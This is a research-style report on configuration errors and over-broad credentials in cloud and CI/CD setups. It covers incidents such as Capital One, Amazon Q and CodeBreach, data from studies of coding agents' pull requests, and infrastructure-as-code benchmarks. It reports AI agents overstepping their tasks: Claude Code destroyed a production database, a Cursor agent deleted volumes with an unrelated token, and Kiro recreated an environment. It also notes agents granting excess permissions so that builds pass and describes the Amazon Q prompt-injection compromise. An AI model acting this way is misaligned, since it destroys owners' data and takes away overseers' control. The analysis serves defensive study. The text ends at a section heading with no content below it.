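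## What have mistakes in these files cost?

GhostAction and wfx-loot began with tokens that attackers had stolen from developers. Other organizations have lost data, or nearly lost it, because of settings they chose themselves, and some of these cases involved no attacker.

Three causes recur: a wrong file or setting, a credential that allows more than its task requires, and a dangerous step that goes ahead without anyone's approval. These can overlap, since a careless IAM policy is a wrong file that also produces an over-broad credential. But they need different remedies, and file review only helps when the mistake is in a file.

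### A firewall that could read customer data

In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, copied the US bank Capital One's data on about 100 million credit card applicants. Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) traces the theft to a misconfigured web application firewall, a program that filters requests to a website, which the bank ran on AWS. The error let an outsider make the firewall relay a request to AWS's metadata service, which gives a server the temporary credentials for its role.

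According to Krebs on Security, this role could list the files in any bucket and read them. A policy line like this one would have that effect:

```json
{"Effect": "Allow", "Action": ["s3:ListBucket", "s3:GetObject"], "Resource": "*"}
```

The line is reconstructed from that description and is not the bank's text. The FBI complaint, as quoted by the Cloud Security Alliance, refers to access to "certain of Capital One's folders", so the real policy may have been narrower.

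Amazon blamed the firewall's settings and denied that its permission system had caused the breach. Those settings let Thompson in, but the role's permissions determined how much she could take. It's unclear whether anyone reviewed the policy that granted them, or whether the bank kept it in a repository. The OCC (2020), a bank regulator, fined Capital One $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before it moved to the cloud and for correcting the deficiencies too slowly. That points to weak oversight of the whole move rather than one careless approval.

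Other companies had made similar mistakes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) alleges that Thompson scanned for servers with misconfigured firewalls and copied data from more than 30 organizations. In the department's *Former hacker sentenced for stealing computer power to mine cryptocurrency*, a US attorney put the damage at more than $250 million. CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker* reports a restitution order of $40.7 million. Both figures cover all the victims, so neither shows how much Capital One's policy alone cost.

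### Builds that strangers could start

AWS later made two mistakes of its own with CodeBuild, its pipeline service. CodeBuild can start a build when someone opens a pull request on GitHub. It needs a GitHub token for this and, by default, keeps the token in the build machine's memory, where code from a stranger's pull request may be able to read it.

In July 2025 an attacker obtained such a token from the project that produces the VS Code extension for Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says the token had inappropriate permissions, which let the attacker commit malicious code to the repository. The next release automatically included that code. Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* dates the malicious commits to 13 July and the release to 17 July. A clean version followed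 about 31 hours later.

The code was meant to start the user's copy of Amazon Q with a malicious prompt. AWS says a syntax error prevented the code from executing. The security company Wiz says the code did run on users' machines but failed because of a typo. AWS found no changes to customers' systems.

In its account of this incident, AWS (2025) describes automatic builds of pull requests and a token taken from the build's memory. It doesn't mention a faulty filter, though people have linked one to the incident. The setting that allowed those builds was wrong for a project that accepts outside contributions, the token had too many permissions, and no one had to approve the build. How the attacker first got in is less certain. The attacker claimed to have used a pull request in late June, but Zenity Labs found no activity that month from the account that later made the malicious commits.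 The attacker may have used another account.

AWS then advised its customers to stop building untrusted pull requests automatically. One option it suggested was a filter that lets only trusted GitHub accounts start a build. A month later, Wiz found that this filter didn't work in four of AWS's own repositories. Wiz's *CodeBreach* describes the flaw, and The Hacker News (2026) gives an approved account number, 755743. Reduced to that one account and written as a CloudFormation setting, the faulty line and its repair look like this:

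```diff
  - Type: ACTOR_ACCOUNT_ID
-   Pattern: 755743
+   Pattern: ^755743$
```

The filter is a regular expression, a pattern that a program searches for in text. The characters `^` and `$` stand for the start and end of the text. Without them, the pattern accepts any account number that contains those six digits, including 226755743.

Wiz needed a GitHub account whose number ended in six particular digits. GitHub numbers new accounts in sequence and, by Wiz's estimate, adds about 200,000 a day, so such a number comes up once in every million accounts, or about every five days. Wiz registered 200 bot accounts at the right moment, got the number, and opened a pull request against the library that JavaScript programs use to call AWS. The build started, and Wiz obtained a token for an automation account with administrator rights over the repository.

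Wiz used the token to make its own account an administrator, then stopped and reported the problem on 25 August 2025. AWS corrected the filters two days later. According to AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026), an audit of its logs showed that nobody else had used the flaw. The damage could have been much greater, because AWS's own web console uses the library.

An ordinary test wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because the filter accepted the approved maintainers and rejected almost everyone else. AWS fairly calls it an error in four projects rather than a flaw in CodeBuild, but its documentation made the error easy to repeat. In April 2026, the examples in AWS's *GitHub webhook events* still put `^` and `$` around branch names but not around account numbers. A person or an agent who copied the example for trusted accounts and filled in a real number would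 have made the same mistake.

The filter was only one cause. Wiz could not have taken over the repository if the token had carried fewer permissions, and a required approval would have held the build until a maintainer allowed it. AWS has since added an approval step for pull request builds.

### A state file on the old computer

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code destroyed the servers and database behind DataTalks.Club, Grigorev's platform for online courses, as he recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He had asked it to help move a different website to AWS. Claude had recommended keeping the two separate, but he put the website into the same Terraform setup as the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

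Terraform's state file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so on the new one Terraform planned to create every existing resource again. Claude Code ran the plan and started the apply. He noticed the long list of new resources and canceled it, but by then Terraform had created some duplicates.

He told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates, using AWS's command-line tool. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder, including the state file, to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. He didn't notice when the agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state with the old one. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to finish the job, and he let it continue.

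That command should have removed the duplicates if run with the newer state, but it ran with the old state and removed the course platform, including its database, network and load balancers. The missing state file had led Terraform to create the duplicates, and restoring the file led it to delete the platform. Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which explains the duplicates better than the deletion.

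AWS deleted the database's snapshots too, because the request was to delete everything. Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that adds about 10 percent to his AWS bill. AWS staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One of the database's tables alone contained 1,943,200 rows.

The harm came from the old state file, which a pull request wouldn't normally include, and not from a bad edit that someone had merged. The Terraform files described the platform correctly, though they lacked deletion protection. The agent's task was to move a website, but its credentials also allowed it to delete the production database. According to Grigorev's timeline, the destructive command ran with automatic approval. If he had first read a list of what it would destroy, he would probably have recognized the course database.

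Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run these commands. He has since moved the state to S3, turned on deletion protection and created backups that Terraform doesn't manage. He no longer lets agents execute anything in his Terraform setup, and he reads each plan and runs the commands himself.

### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about why an AWS service went down in December 2025. The newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's report, engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year* quotes a source who says the engineers let the agent work "without intervention". The newspaper's sources also described a second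 outage involving an AI tool.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking AWS spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon argued that the misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any tool, or with none. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorization by default. Amazon also denies that the second outage happened.

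The two accounts of the December event are more compatible than they sound. In its reply, Amazon doesn't deny that the engineer was using Kiro or that Kiro deleted something. The role explains why the deletion was possible, but not why Kiro attempted it. An engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but Amazon doesn't say why one would have. Kiro apparently did what the role and its settings allowed, and nothing in the newspaper's account suggests that it got around a restriction.

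Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the role, and outsiders can't question the newspaper's anonymous sources. The most useful detail may be that Amazon's remedy includes mandatory peer review for production access. This suggests that both the role and a missing approval contributed, although the phrase could mean reviewing who gets access rather than what they do with it. The dispute over the second outage is unresolved.

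### PocketOS, where there was no edit to review

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. It lost its database and backups on 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Crane blames Cursor's coding agent, which was running Claude Opus 4.6.

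According to a post on Bubbles, the agent was working in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using a token it found in a file unrelated to the task. Someone had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete production volumes. Railway didn't ask for confirmation, and it stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so the backups were deleted too.

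The Verge recommends some skepticism because part of this story comes from the chatbot's explanation of its own behavior. That caution applies mainly to why the agent acted, since Railway can check what the token allowed and which call deleted the volume without asking the agent. Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup until Railway restored the lost data from copies stored elsewhere.

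No one had changed a Terraform file, a workflow or a policy, so a rule requiring two approvals for such changes would not have applied. A scan for secrets might have found the token in the code, but it would not necessarily have shown that a token meant for domains could delete a database. PocketOS needed a token limited to domains, or a hosting provider that asked for confirmation before deleting a volume.

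### The three causes compared

| Case | Wrong file or setting | Over-broad credential | Missing approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One, 2019 | Firewall settings and the role's policy | A firewall's role could read customer data | Unclear |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Automatic builds of outsiders' pull requests | GitHub token that could write | Before the build |
| CodeBreach, August 2025 | Account filter without `^` and `$` | GitHub token with administrator rights | Before the build |
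| Kiro, December 2025 | The role's policy, according to Amazon | Role broader than expected | Probably |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Old state file, no deletion protection | Agent could delete production | Before the destroy |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | None reported | Domain token that could delete volumes | Before the deletion |

All six cases involved an over-broad credential. This is partly a selection effect, because if an agent tries to delete a database with a credential that doesn't allow it, AWS returns an error and no one reports the attempt. Still, narrower credentials would have reduced the harm in every case, whereas closer review of proposed edits would clearly have helped only where someone had written a bad policy or filter.

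File reviewers also could not check some of the over-broad credentials. A team can review a role's policy in a repository, but the GitHub and Railway tokens got their permissions when somebody created them on another company's service, and a pull request may never show what they allow.

At Capital One and in the CodeBuild projects, the excess permissions did no harm until an outsider found a way to use them. In the three cases with agents, the agent itself used the permissions during ordinary work, with no outsider involved. People could already delete the wrong database, but giving an agent a broad credential adds another way for a company to lose data without being attacked.

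### Why these cases don't give a rate

Fortune wrote in March 2026 that errors in AI-assisted development "are starting to pile up". They would pile up even if agents were becoming more careful, as long as people used them more. Calculating an error rate requires both the number of harmful mistakes and the number of sessions in which an agent could have made one, and press reports don't give the second number. Three cases would be alarming in 10,000 agent sessions with production access but remarkably few in 100 million.

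Published accounts are also an unreliable guide to how many mistakes happen. The public knows about the DataTalks.Club and PocketOS incidents because the founders chose to write about them, and about the Kiro incident because employees talked to a newspaper. A company that quietly restores a backup has little reason to tell anyone. But a dramatic case can produce dozens of articles, so anyone who counts articles will count it many times.

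Incident databases have the same problems. The AI Incident Database (2026) documents the PocketOS case with a press article. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an AI incident monitor, states that Grigorev lost 2.5 years of data, but he recovered it within a day. The Kiro case is also hard to classify because it is an AI incident by the Financial Times's account and an access-control error by Amazon's.

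Comparing agents with people would require the same figures for mistakes people make by hand, which attract less attention. One reader asked under Grigorev's post whether he had also written an article after wiping a production server himself.

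## How often do coding agents change these files, and who reviews the changes?

Public repositories provide part of the number missing from press reports. Anyone can count the pull requests that agents open there, see which files they change, and check whether somebody commented before the merge. Ghaleb, Barrak and colleagues, and Soualhi and Suleiman have each done this for pipeline or infrastructure files. They studied different files in different months, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between their findings.

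### A small share of what agents do

Ghaleb used a version of AIDev, a public dataset, with 33,596 pull requests that agents opened on GitHub. Agents changed YAML files in 8,031 of these pull requests, across 1,605 repositories. GitHub's workflow files and most Kubernetes manifests are written in YAML, but so are many ordinary settings files. YAML files accounted for 3.25 percent of the 711,923 file changes. The paper's abstract gives that figure as the share for pipeline configuration, but only 7,817 of the changes, about 1.1 percent, involved pipeline files.

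Pipeline edits are more common when counted by pull request, which is the unit reviewers deal with, than by single file change. In Ghaleb's data on merges, 2,383 of 33,580 agent pull requests (about 7 percent) changed a pipeline file.

Soualhi and Suleiman found a similar share using a broader definition that also includes container files, Terraform and deployment scripts. They studied merged pull requests from June and July 2025 in repositories with more than 100 stars. Their data came from a later version of AIDev, with 21,855 agent pull requests, and from MOSAIC-3M, with 2,570 by agents and 2,574 by people. Agents changed both application code and infrastructure in 4.48 percent of their pull requests in AIDev and 4.55 percent in MOSAIC-3M, compared with 3.30 percent for people. Another 4 to 5 percent of the agents' pull requests changed infrastructure but no application code, so roughly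 one in ten changed infrastructure.

Most of these edits were small. About half of the mixed pull requests in AIDev, and nearly two thirds in MOSAIC-3M, changed a single infrastructure file. More than 70 percent of mixed pull requests changed a pipeline file, while fewer than 10 percent changed a Terraform file or similar template. So in mid-2025, agents mostly adjusted existing workflows and rarely built new cloud infrastructure.

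The rates differ widely between agents. In AIDev, 15.4 percent of Copilot's merged pull requests mixed application and infrastructure changes, compared with 1.9 percent of Codex's. Codex opened more than three quarters of the pull requests in that dataset, so the overall figure mostly reflects how people used Codex.

### A growing share of infrastructure work

Barrak and colleagues selected pull requests by infrastructure tool rather than by agent. They searched GitHub for pull requests that mentioned Terraform, Ansible, CloudFormation, Puppet or Chef, and kept those that changed at least one of these tools' files. This gave them 349,156 pull requests from 49,241 repositories, opened between January 2025 and May 2026. The study did not cover workflow files.

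Before May 2025, agents opened fewer than 100 of these pull requests a month. In May 2026 they opened 8,057, nearly a quarter of that month's total. Agents' infrastructure edits can therefore be a large share of what infrastructure teams have to review, even if they are a small share of agents' work.

Barrak and colleagues call these pull requests disclosed when an agent's own account opened them or their description named an agent. They found the rest, the silent-agent pull requests, by searching every commit for traces such as a co-author line or the footer "Generated with Claude Code", which also appeared on Nx's title check. There were 27,842 silent-agent pull requests and 10,779 disclosed ones, a ratio of 2.6 to 1. From June 2025, the disclosed ones stayed between about 700 and 1,300 a month, so nearly all the later growth came from silent ones.

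An agent's work can be "silent" without anyone hiding it. Anyone who opens the commit can see the trace, but the pull request appears under a colleague's name. A review rule that applies only to agents' accounts would therefore miss most of this work. The count is also a minimum, because developers can turn the footer off or paste an agent's output into their own commits.

Agents' pull requests were also larger. The median pull request changed 302 lines in 8 files for silent agents, 247 lines in 7 files for disclosed agents, and 71 lines in 4 files for people. To catch a one-line edit that grants a permission, a reviewer would have to check about four times as many lines in a typical agent's pull request as in a typical person's.

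### What merge rates can tell

Maintainers merged 87.4 percent of pull requests from silent agents, which work under a developer's name. They merged 78.9 percent of people's pull requests and 76.3 percent of those from disclosed agents. The higher rate for silent agents may reflect the repositories they worked in. Maintainers merged 86.2 percent of people's pull requests in repositories where silent agents were active, compared with 75.6 percent elsewhere.

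The order changed when Barrak and colleagues compared pull requests within the same repository and adjusted for size, tool and month. Maintainers merged silent-agent pull requests 4.0 percentage points less often than people's, and disclosed-agent ones 10.4 points less often. In a smaller sample that excluded demonstration projects and limited how much the most active repositories contributed, the gaps were 2.1 and 8.4 points. Adjusting for the type of change did not alter those two gaps.

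Developers who submit an agent's work themselves may have discarded the bad attempts first, so the larger gap doesn't necessarily show distrust of visible agents. Copilot's results fit this explanation, since maintainers merged 86.6 percent of its pull requests when a developer pushed the commits and 70.3 percent when Copilot opened them itself.

A refused pull request does not show that a reviewer found a flaw. Barrak and colleagues estimate that no reason was stated for three quarters of the refused pull requests that disclosed an agent, and for more than half of those that did not. They read 60 refused agent pull requests closely and found only four where the closure explicitly concerned agent-generated work.

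Ghaleb compared agents' pull requests only with each other, without a human comparison group. Maintainers merged 67.77 percent of those that changed pipeline files and 71.80 percent of the others. This four-point gap reflects the mix of agents more than reviewers' caution, because Codex had the highest merge rates and supplied most of the pull requests without pipeline changes, which raised that group's average. For three of the five agents, maintainers merged pipeline pull requests at a higher rate than the others. The rates were 58.67 and 40.92 percent for Copilot, and 63.37 and 52.52 percent for Devin. Claude Code's difference was only two points and could easily be chance.

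### Why a passing build says little about security

Ghaleb also examined 99,930 completed runs of GitHub workflows. Runs succeeded 75.59 percent of the time for pull requests that changed workflow files and 74.87 percent of the time for other pull requests, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their regular code, which is fair if "reliable" means that the workflow runs succeed.

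A run succeeds when its commands finish without an error, and excess permissions don't cause errors. If the shop's workflow fails because its token can't write to the repository, an agent can make it pass by granting write access to everything, and the build will look the same as if the agent had granted only the permission needed. A Terraform plan also succeeds when a policy allows `s3:*` on every bucket. Similarly, Nx's title check would have passed on every ordinary title.

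Sometimes the build doesn't run the changed lines. A deployment job that starts only on pushes to `main` won't run until after the merge. With `pull_request_target`, GitHub runs the workflow file from the default branch, so the proposed version isn't tested. If the pull request also weakens the checks, for example by adding `continue-on-error`, a green mark is even weaker evidence that the change works.

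Maintainers nevertheless seem to rely on these marks. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that each additional failed check is associated with about 15 percent lower odds of merging. An agent that removes a permission error by granting excessive permissions may therefore make its pull request more likely to be merged.

### Wider permissions and equal smells

Barrak and colleagues estimated how many pull requests broadened someone's access, which is more closely related to security. The shares were 14.2 percent for silent agents, 9.5 percent for disclosed agents and 9.8 percent for people. Because the human audit behind these estimates was small, they accept a difference only if it holds under two ways of calculating the uncertainty. The difference between silent agents and people did not meet that standard.

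An estimated 24.1 percent of agents' changes that add resources to an existing module also expand access. This share is high, but there is no matching figure for people, so it doesn't show that agents grant more access than people do. New resources often need new permissions. For example, if the shop adds a message queue, some program needs permission to read from it. The estimate doesn't separate necessary increases in access from unnecessary ones.

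Maintainers merged pull requests that broadened permissions 1.6 percentage points less often when they came from silent agents than when they came from people in the same repositories, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.5 points less to 0.3 points more. This is not clear evidence that maintainers were warier of permissions granted by an agent than of those granted by a colleague, though they may not have known that an agent was involved.

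The volume matters even if agents and people broaden access equally often. If the estimated shares also held in May 2026, agents opened somewhat more than 1,000 infrastructure pull requests widening someone's permissions in that month. A year and a half earlier, they opened hardly any.

Barrak and colleagues compared how often agents and people introduce "smells", which are patterns in a file that often point to a problem. They paired 2,645 agent pull requests with human ones from the same repository and period, all of which changed Terraform files for AWS. Agents introduced at least one smell in 10.4 percent of the pairs and people in 10.3 percent. Given the uncertainty, agents' odds of introducing a smell could be anywhere from 17 percent lower to 25 percent higher than people's.

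The six smells concern wasted resources and maintainability, such as oversized servers, logs that nobody deletes, and too many resources in one file. The most common was a missing remote location for Terraform's state, which also affects security because a state file can contain passwords. But the detector didn't look for passwords, wildcards or open ports, so the equal rates aren't evidence that agents' configuration is equally safe, which benchmarks test more directly.

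### Merges without an outside reviewer

Soualhi and Suleiman wanted to know whether infrastructure changes attract more review. Simply comparing mixed pull requests with application-only ones would mislead, because mixed ones tend to be larger. They therefore paired each mixed pull request with an application-only one by the same agent, in the same part of a codebase and the same family of languages, with or without tests, and with a similar number of application files. They did the same for people. Then they counted the pull requests that merged without a single review or comment from anyone other than the author, ignoring bots:

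| Authors and dataset | Matched pairs | Application code only | Application and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, MOSAIC-3M | 79 | 21.5% | 19.0% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | 80 | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| Agents, AIDev | 687 | 47.2% | 43.1% |

Between 43.1 and 56.2 percent of agents' mixed pull requests merged with no visible outside attention, typically in about half an hour. Those that people reviewed took a median of 16 hours in MOSAIC-3M and 50 hours in AIDev.

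Adding infrastructure changes went with somewhat more review in AIDev and less in MOSAIC-3M. Soualhi and Suleiman take this as a sign that oversight of agents is volatile, but the MOSAIC-3M result rests on 80 pairs. The share of agent pull requests merged without outside review rose from 42.5 to 56.2 percent, a difference of 11 pull requests that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AIDev result is statistically firmer, but the change is only four points. Neither result supports a general claim that infrastructure changes raise or lower the amount of review. In MOSAIC-3M, 45 of the 80 mixed pull requests by agents merged without outside review, compared with 15 of the 79 by people, and this difference is harder to attribute to chance.

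Large pull requests are underrepresented in both datasets. The comparison excluded about 30 percent of the mixed pull requests in AIDev, and a third of the agents' mixed pull requests in MOSAIC-3M, because they had no match of similar size. Many others had already been dropped from AIDev because GitHub's interface doesn't return the list of files for very large pull requests. Of the 5,015 dropped for this reason, 5,004 were Claude Code's. Those made up 94.5 percent of Claude Code's merged pull requests in those two months, so we can learn almost nothing about that agent from the AIDev results.

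The same study found that agents' pull requests had 63.7 percent lower odds of being reviewed than people's. That figure covers 2,232 pull requests of every kind by contributors with no formal role in the project, so it isn't specific to infrastructure changes. Odds also make the difference seem larger than it is to most readers. Reviewers examined 82.7 percent of the human pull requests in this group and 63.6 percent of the agents', a gap of 19 percentage points.

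### Who counts as a reviewer

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied who reviews agents' pull requests in general, not only those that change infrastructure or CI/CD files. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, they found that 61.4 percent of the 33,596 agent pull requests in the AIDev dataset had no recorded review. Of those with a recorded review, 58.8 percent were reviewed only by other AI systems. By these counts, a person reviewed about 16 percent of the agents' pull requests.

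That low figure partly reflects which repositories agents work in. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, about 30 percent of agents' pull requests and 31 percent of people's had a human reviewer, according to counts published by Duma and colleagues. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with 1.6 percent of those on people's pull requests. Such an instruction shows that a person was involved, but not that they read the permissions in the change.

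Human review of agent pull requests has also become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers the full pull request histories of 2,860 repositories up to February 2026. The share of merged agent pull requests without any human review fell from more than 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 12 percent, while the share for people's merged pull requests stayed at about 14 percent.

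Agarwal and colleagues count comments by the person who started the agent as human review, whereas Soualhi and Suleiman exclude the author's own comments. In an average project over the whole period, the person who started the agent was the only human to review 40.1 percent of merged agent pull requests, while 21.5 percent of people's merged pull requests were reviewed only by their author. If pull requests that nobody reviewed are included, about three quarters of the agents' pull requests had no second person involved, compared with about half of people's.

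How carefully developers review their own agent's changes depends on how they worked. A developer who asks for a new database and then reads every line of the agent's Terraform code is checking work they didn't write, which is better than an author rereading their own. But after watching the agent struggle with a permission error for an hour, a developer may just be glad the error is gone and review the fix less carefully. The records on GitHub look the same in both cases.

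Reviewers can also pay less attention to each line even as more pull requests get a review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that in leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026, code output grew while human review comments per line declined. Comments are a rough measure of attention, since a careful reviewer may find nothing to say, but the decline is consistent with the size of agents' pull requests.

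### How far the three studies agree

The merge gaps are compatible with the unreviewed merges, because a maintainer can reject a larger share of agents' pull requests than of people's and still merge the rest without comment. Soualhi and Suleiman looked only at merged pull requests, so their data excludes the rejected ones that widen the gap in Barrak and colleagues' results.

Timing is a bigger obstacle to combining the results. The pull requests behind the figures on pipeline edits and unreviewed merges date from July 2025 or earlier, when agents were only starting to open infrastructure pull requests in large numbers. AIDev also consists mainly of openly attributed agent work, while most of the later infrastructure work came from silent agents. The range of 43 to 56 percent therefore describes only one summer. The later rise in review coverage suggests that the unreviewed share may since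 have fallen, but nobody has published a newer figure for infrastructure files.

All of Ghaleb's data, all of the agent data that Duma and colleagues used, and most of Soualhi and Suleiman's data came from AIDev, so similar findings in these studies are partly based on the same pull requests. All of the studies cover public repositories, and their findings may not apply to private ones, where a company may require two approvals for every Terraform change or none at all.

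### What happens after the merge

Several groups have followed agents' code after the merge, but none reports results for infrastructure files separately, so the harm from agents' changes to these files remains unmeasured. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for later pull requests that repaired a merged one within 30 days. It found one for 3.68 percent of agents' pull requests and 2.34 percent of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests.

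Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found that developers reverted 6.1 percent of Codex's merged pull requests within 90 days, compared with 11.5 percent of people's and 14.5 percent of Devin's. Kraishan also searched the added lines for insecure patterns, but only in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, so the search would have missed a wildcard in a Terraform policy.

The most relevant evidence on review comes from *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026), which tracked 182 repositories for 13 months. Developers and agents changed agent-written lines about as often as human-written lines overall, but corrected the agent-written lines at a 49 percent higher rate. In projects that merged more often without review, agents' code needed more later changes relative to people's, roughly 6 percent more for each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed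 merges. This is a correlation, and other bad habits in projects that skip review may help explain it.

Such findings can depend on how researchers measure them. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) ran 88 versions of one analysis on the same source files. When every line counted as independent evidence, 15 of the 22 versions for Devin showed developers modifying its code sooner than human-written code. Only 3 did when the analysis allowed for lines from the same repository changing together. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the extra corrections depended on how they classified the purpose of each later commit.

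Even a perfect count of repairs would be a poor measure for access policies. If an agent breaks the checkout page, somebody fixes it because customers complain. But nobody complains when an agent gives the invoice service access to all 40 buckets, because the service works. The line may stay in the file for years, and a study of repairs would count it as a success.

To measure harm, researchers would have to link a merged change to the permissions that took effect, and then to cloud logs that show whether anyone misused those permissions. Companies have those logs for their own accounts, but public repositories don't contain them.

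## How correct and how safe is the configuration that agents write?

Studies of public repositories can't compare agents on equal terms because every pull request is a different task. Controlled tests give each model the same request and grade the answers by the same rules. In most of these tests, a model writes a file from a short description. A coding agent can also read documentation, run Terraform and correct its mistakes, so the scores probably understate how often an agent produces a working file. The scores are less useful for judging whether that file is safe.

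### Does the file match the request?

*IaC-Eval* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gave models 458 descriptions of AWS infrastructure and asked for the Terraform code. Its grader first ran `terraform plan` on each answer and rejected any that produced errors. It then compared the planned resources, without deploying them, with rules that an expert had written for that task, for example that a database proxy must exist and its timeout must fall within a certain range. The best model, GPT-4, passed 19.36 percent of the time, compared with 86.6 percent on a Python programming benchmark.

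Faults in the benchmark may have lowered some of these early scores. Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) ran the reference answers for *IaC Generation with LLMs*, and only 59 percent completed a plan. They also corrected errors or overly strict rules in 117 of the 458 rule files. GPT-4o passed 27.1 percent of the tasks on the repaired benchmark.

Of the 458 files, 288 failed Terraform's technical checks, with 774 errors between them. The most common error, with 326 cases, was an argument (a named setting) that the resource doesn't accept. Only 17 of those arguments were listed as deprecated in the change log of Terraform's AWS provider going back to 2017, so GPT-4o had apparently invented the other 309 rather than taken them from old documentation. It had also invented all 44 unknown resource types.

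Invented arguments waste time but are fairly harmless, because Terraform rejects them. The 46 files that passed the technical checks but didn't do what the user had asked are more troubling. In one case, the user asked for a serverless cluster and GPT-4o wrote an ordinary one, which would not produce an error message.

In 2026, Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, tested newer models and more agent-like methods on 186 updated tasks:

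| Test | Model and method | Tasks | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kon and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | 458 | 19.4% |
| Nekrasov and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | 458, repaired | 27.1% |
| Jouini, 2026 | GPT-4o | 186 | 41.4% |
| Jouini, 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 186 | 62.4% |
| Jouini, 2026 | GPT-4o, looking up documentation | 186 | 70.4% |
| Jouini, 2026 | GPT-4o, with documentation and up to three retries | 186 | 84.4% |

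Comparing scores across the table's rows overstates how much the models improved. GPT-4o appears in two of the tests, and its scores without documentation differ by 14 points, which must come from differences in tasks, prompts and settings. In Jouini's test, the newer model scored 21 points higher than the older one. Documentation and retries added 43 points, so the older model with them outscored the newer model without them.

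Of the 29 tasks that GPT-4o still failed after its retries, 14 produced a valid plan that broke the grader's rules. When Jouini put those rules in the prompt, such failures fell to three and the score rose to 93.0 percent. That score isn't comparable with the others because the model was given the grading rules. But the drop in failures suggests that most of them came from requirements the request hadn't stated clearly enough, so a developer who leaves out a requirement can expect valid plans that don't meet it.

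These tasks all start from an empty file, whereas agents mostly edit existing ones. *SWE-InfraBench*, by Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, asks models to change existing AWS infrastructure code and checks the results with unit tests. One of the models, Mistral Large, wrote edits that fit into the codebase 89 percent of the time, but the benchmark counted only 14 percent of its solutions as correct.

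### Builds and clusters

*DevOps-Gym* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on more than 700 tasks from Java and Go projects. In 54 of them, an agent had to repair a failing build or set up a new one, for instance by moving a project from one build tool to another. It passed if the build ran without errors and, for new setups, the resulting software also passed its tests. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 28 of the 54 (51.85 percent). Aider, another coding agent, solved three with the same model, so the software around a model can matter a great deal. The most common cause of failure was a gap in specialized knowledge, such as how a build tool handles its plugins.

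No agent completed any of DevOps-Gym's longer tasks, which required fixing the build, finding a performance problem in the running program, repairing it and writing a test. The results are for models from 2025, and the benchmark excludes pipeline automation and infrastructure management, so it is weak evidence about how well agents write workflow files or Terraform.

Newer benchmarks come closer to real deployments. *New SIG Apps subproject* (Kuo, May 2026) announced a Kubernetes project that includes DevOps Bench, a benchmark for agents that operate clusters. The standings page, GKE Labs' *Devops Bench for Autonomous Operations*, ranks agents by how well they fulfill each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. It also compares their speed and the amount of text they process, but has no separate column for security.

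*FDE-Bench* (2026) has 136 deployment tasks, such as replacing a database credential in Kubernetes, and grades both the files and the behavior of the running system. Partial scores, even 50 percent, may mean very little, because an agent that did nothing scored above zero on 65 tasks and a generic placeholder solution most often earned half the points.

Agents can already do well at small repairs on live clusters. Ryumshyn's *Benchmarks- Kubernetes MCP Servers Passed. That Was Not Enough* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all ten scenarios in a May 2026 test. Ten scenarios from one small project prove little, and Ryumshyn calls a final pass or fail "too weak" for judging infrastructure agents. Finding the cause of a fault seems harder. The leading models scored below 50 percent at diagnosing Kubernetes incidents in Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (May 2026).

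### How many files meet security rules?

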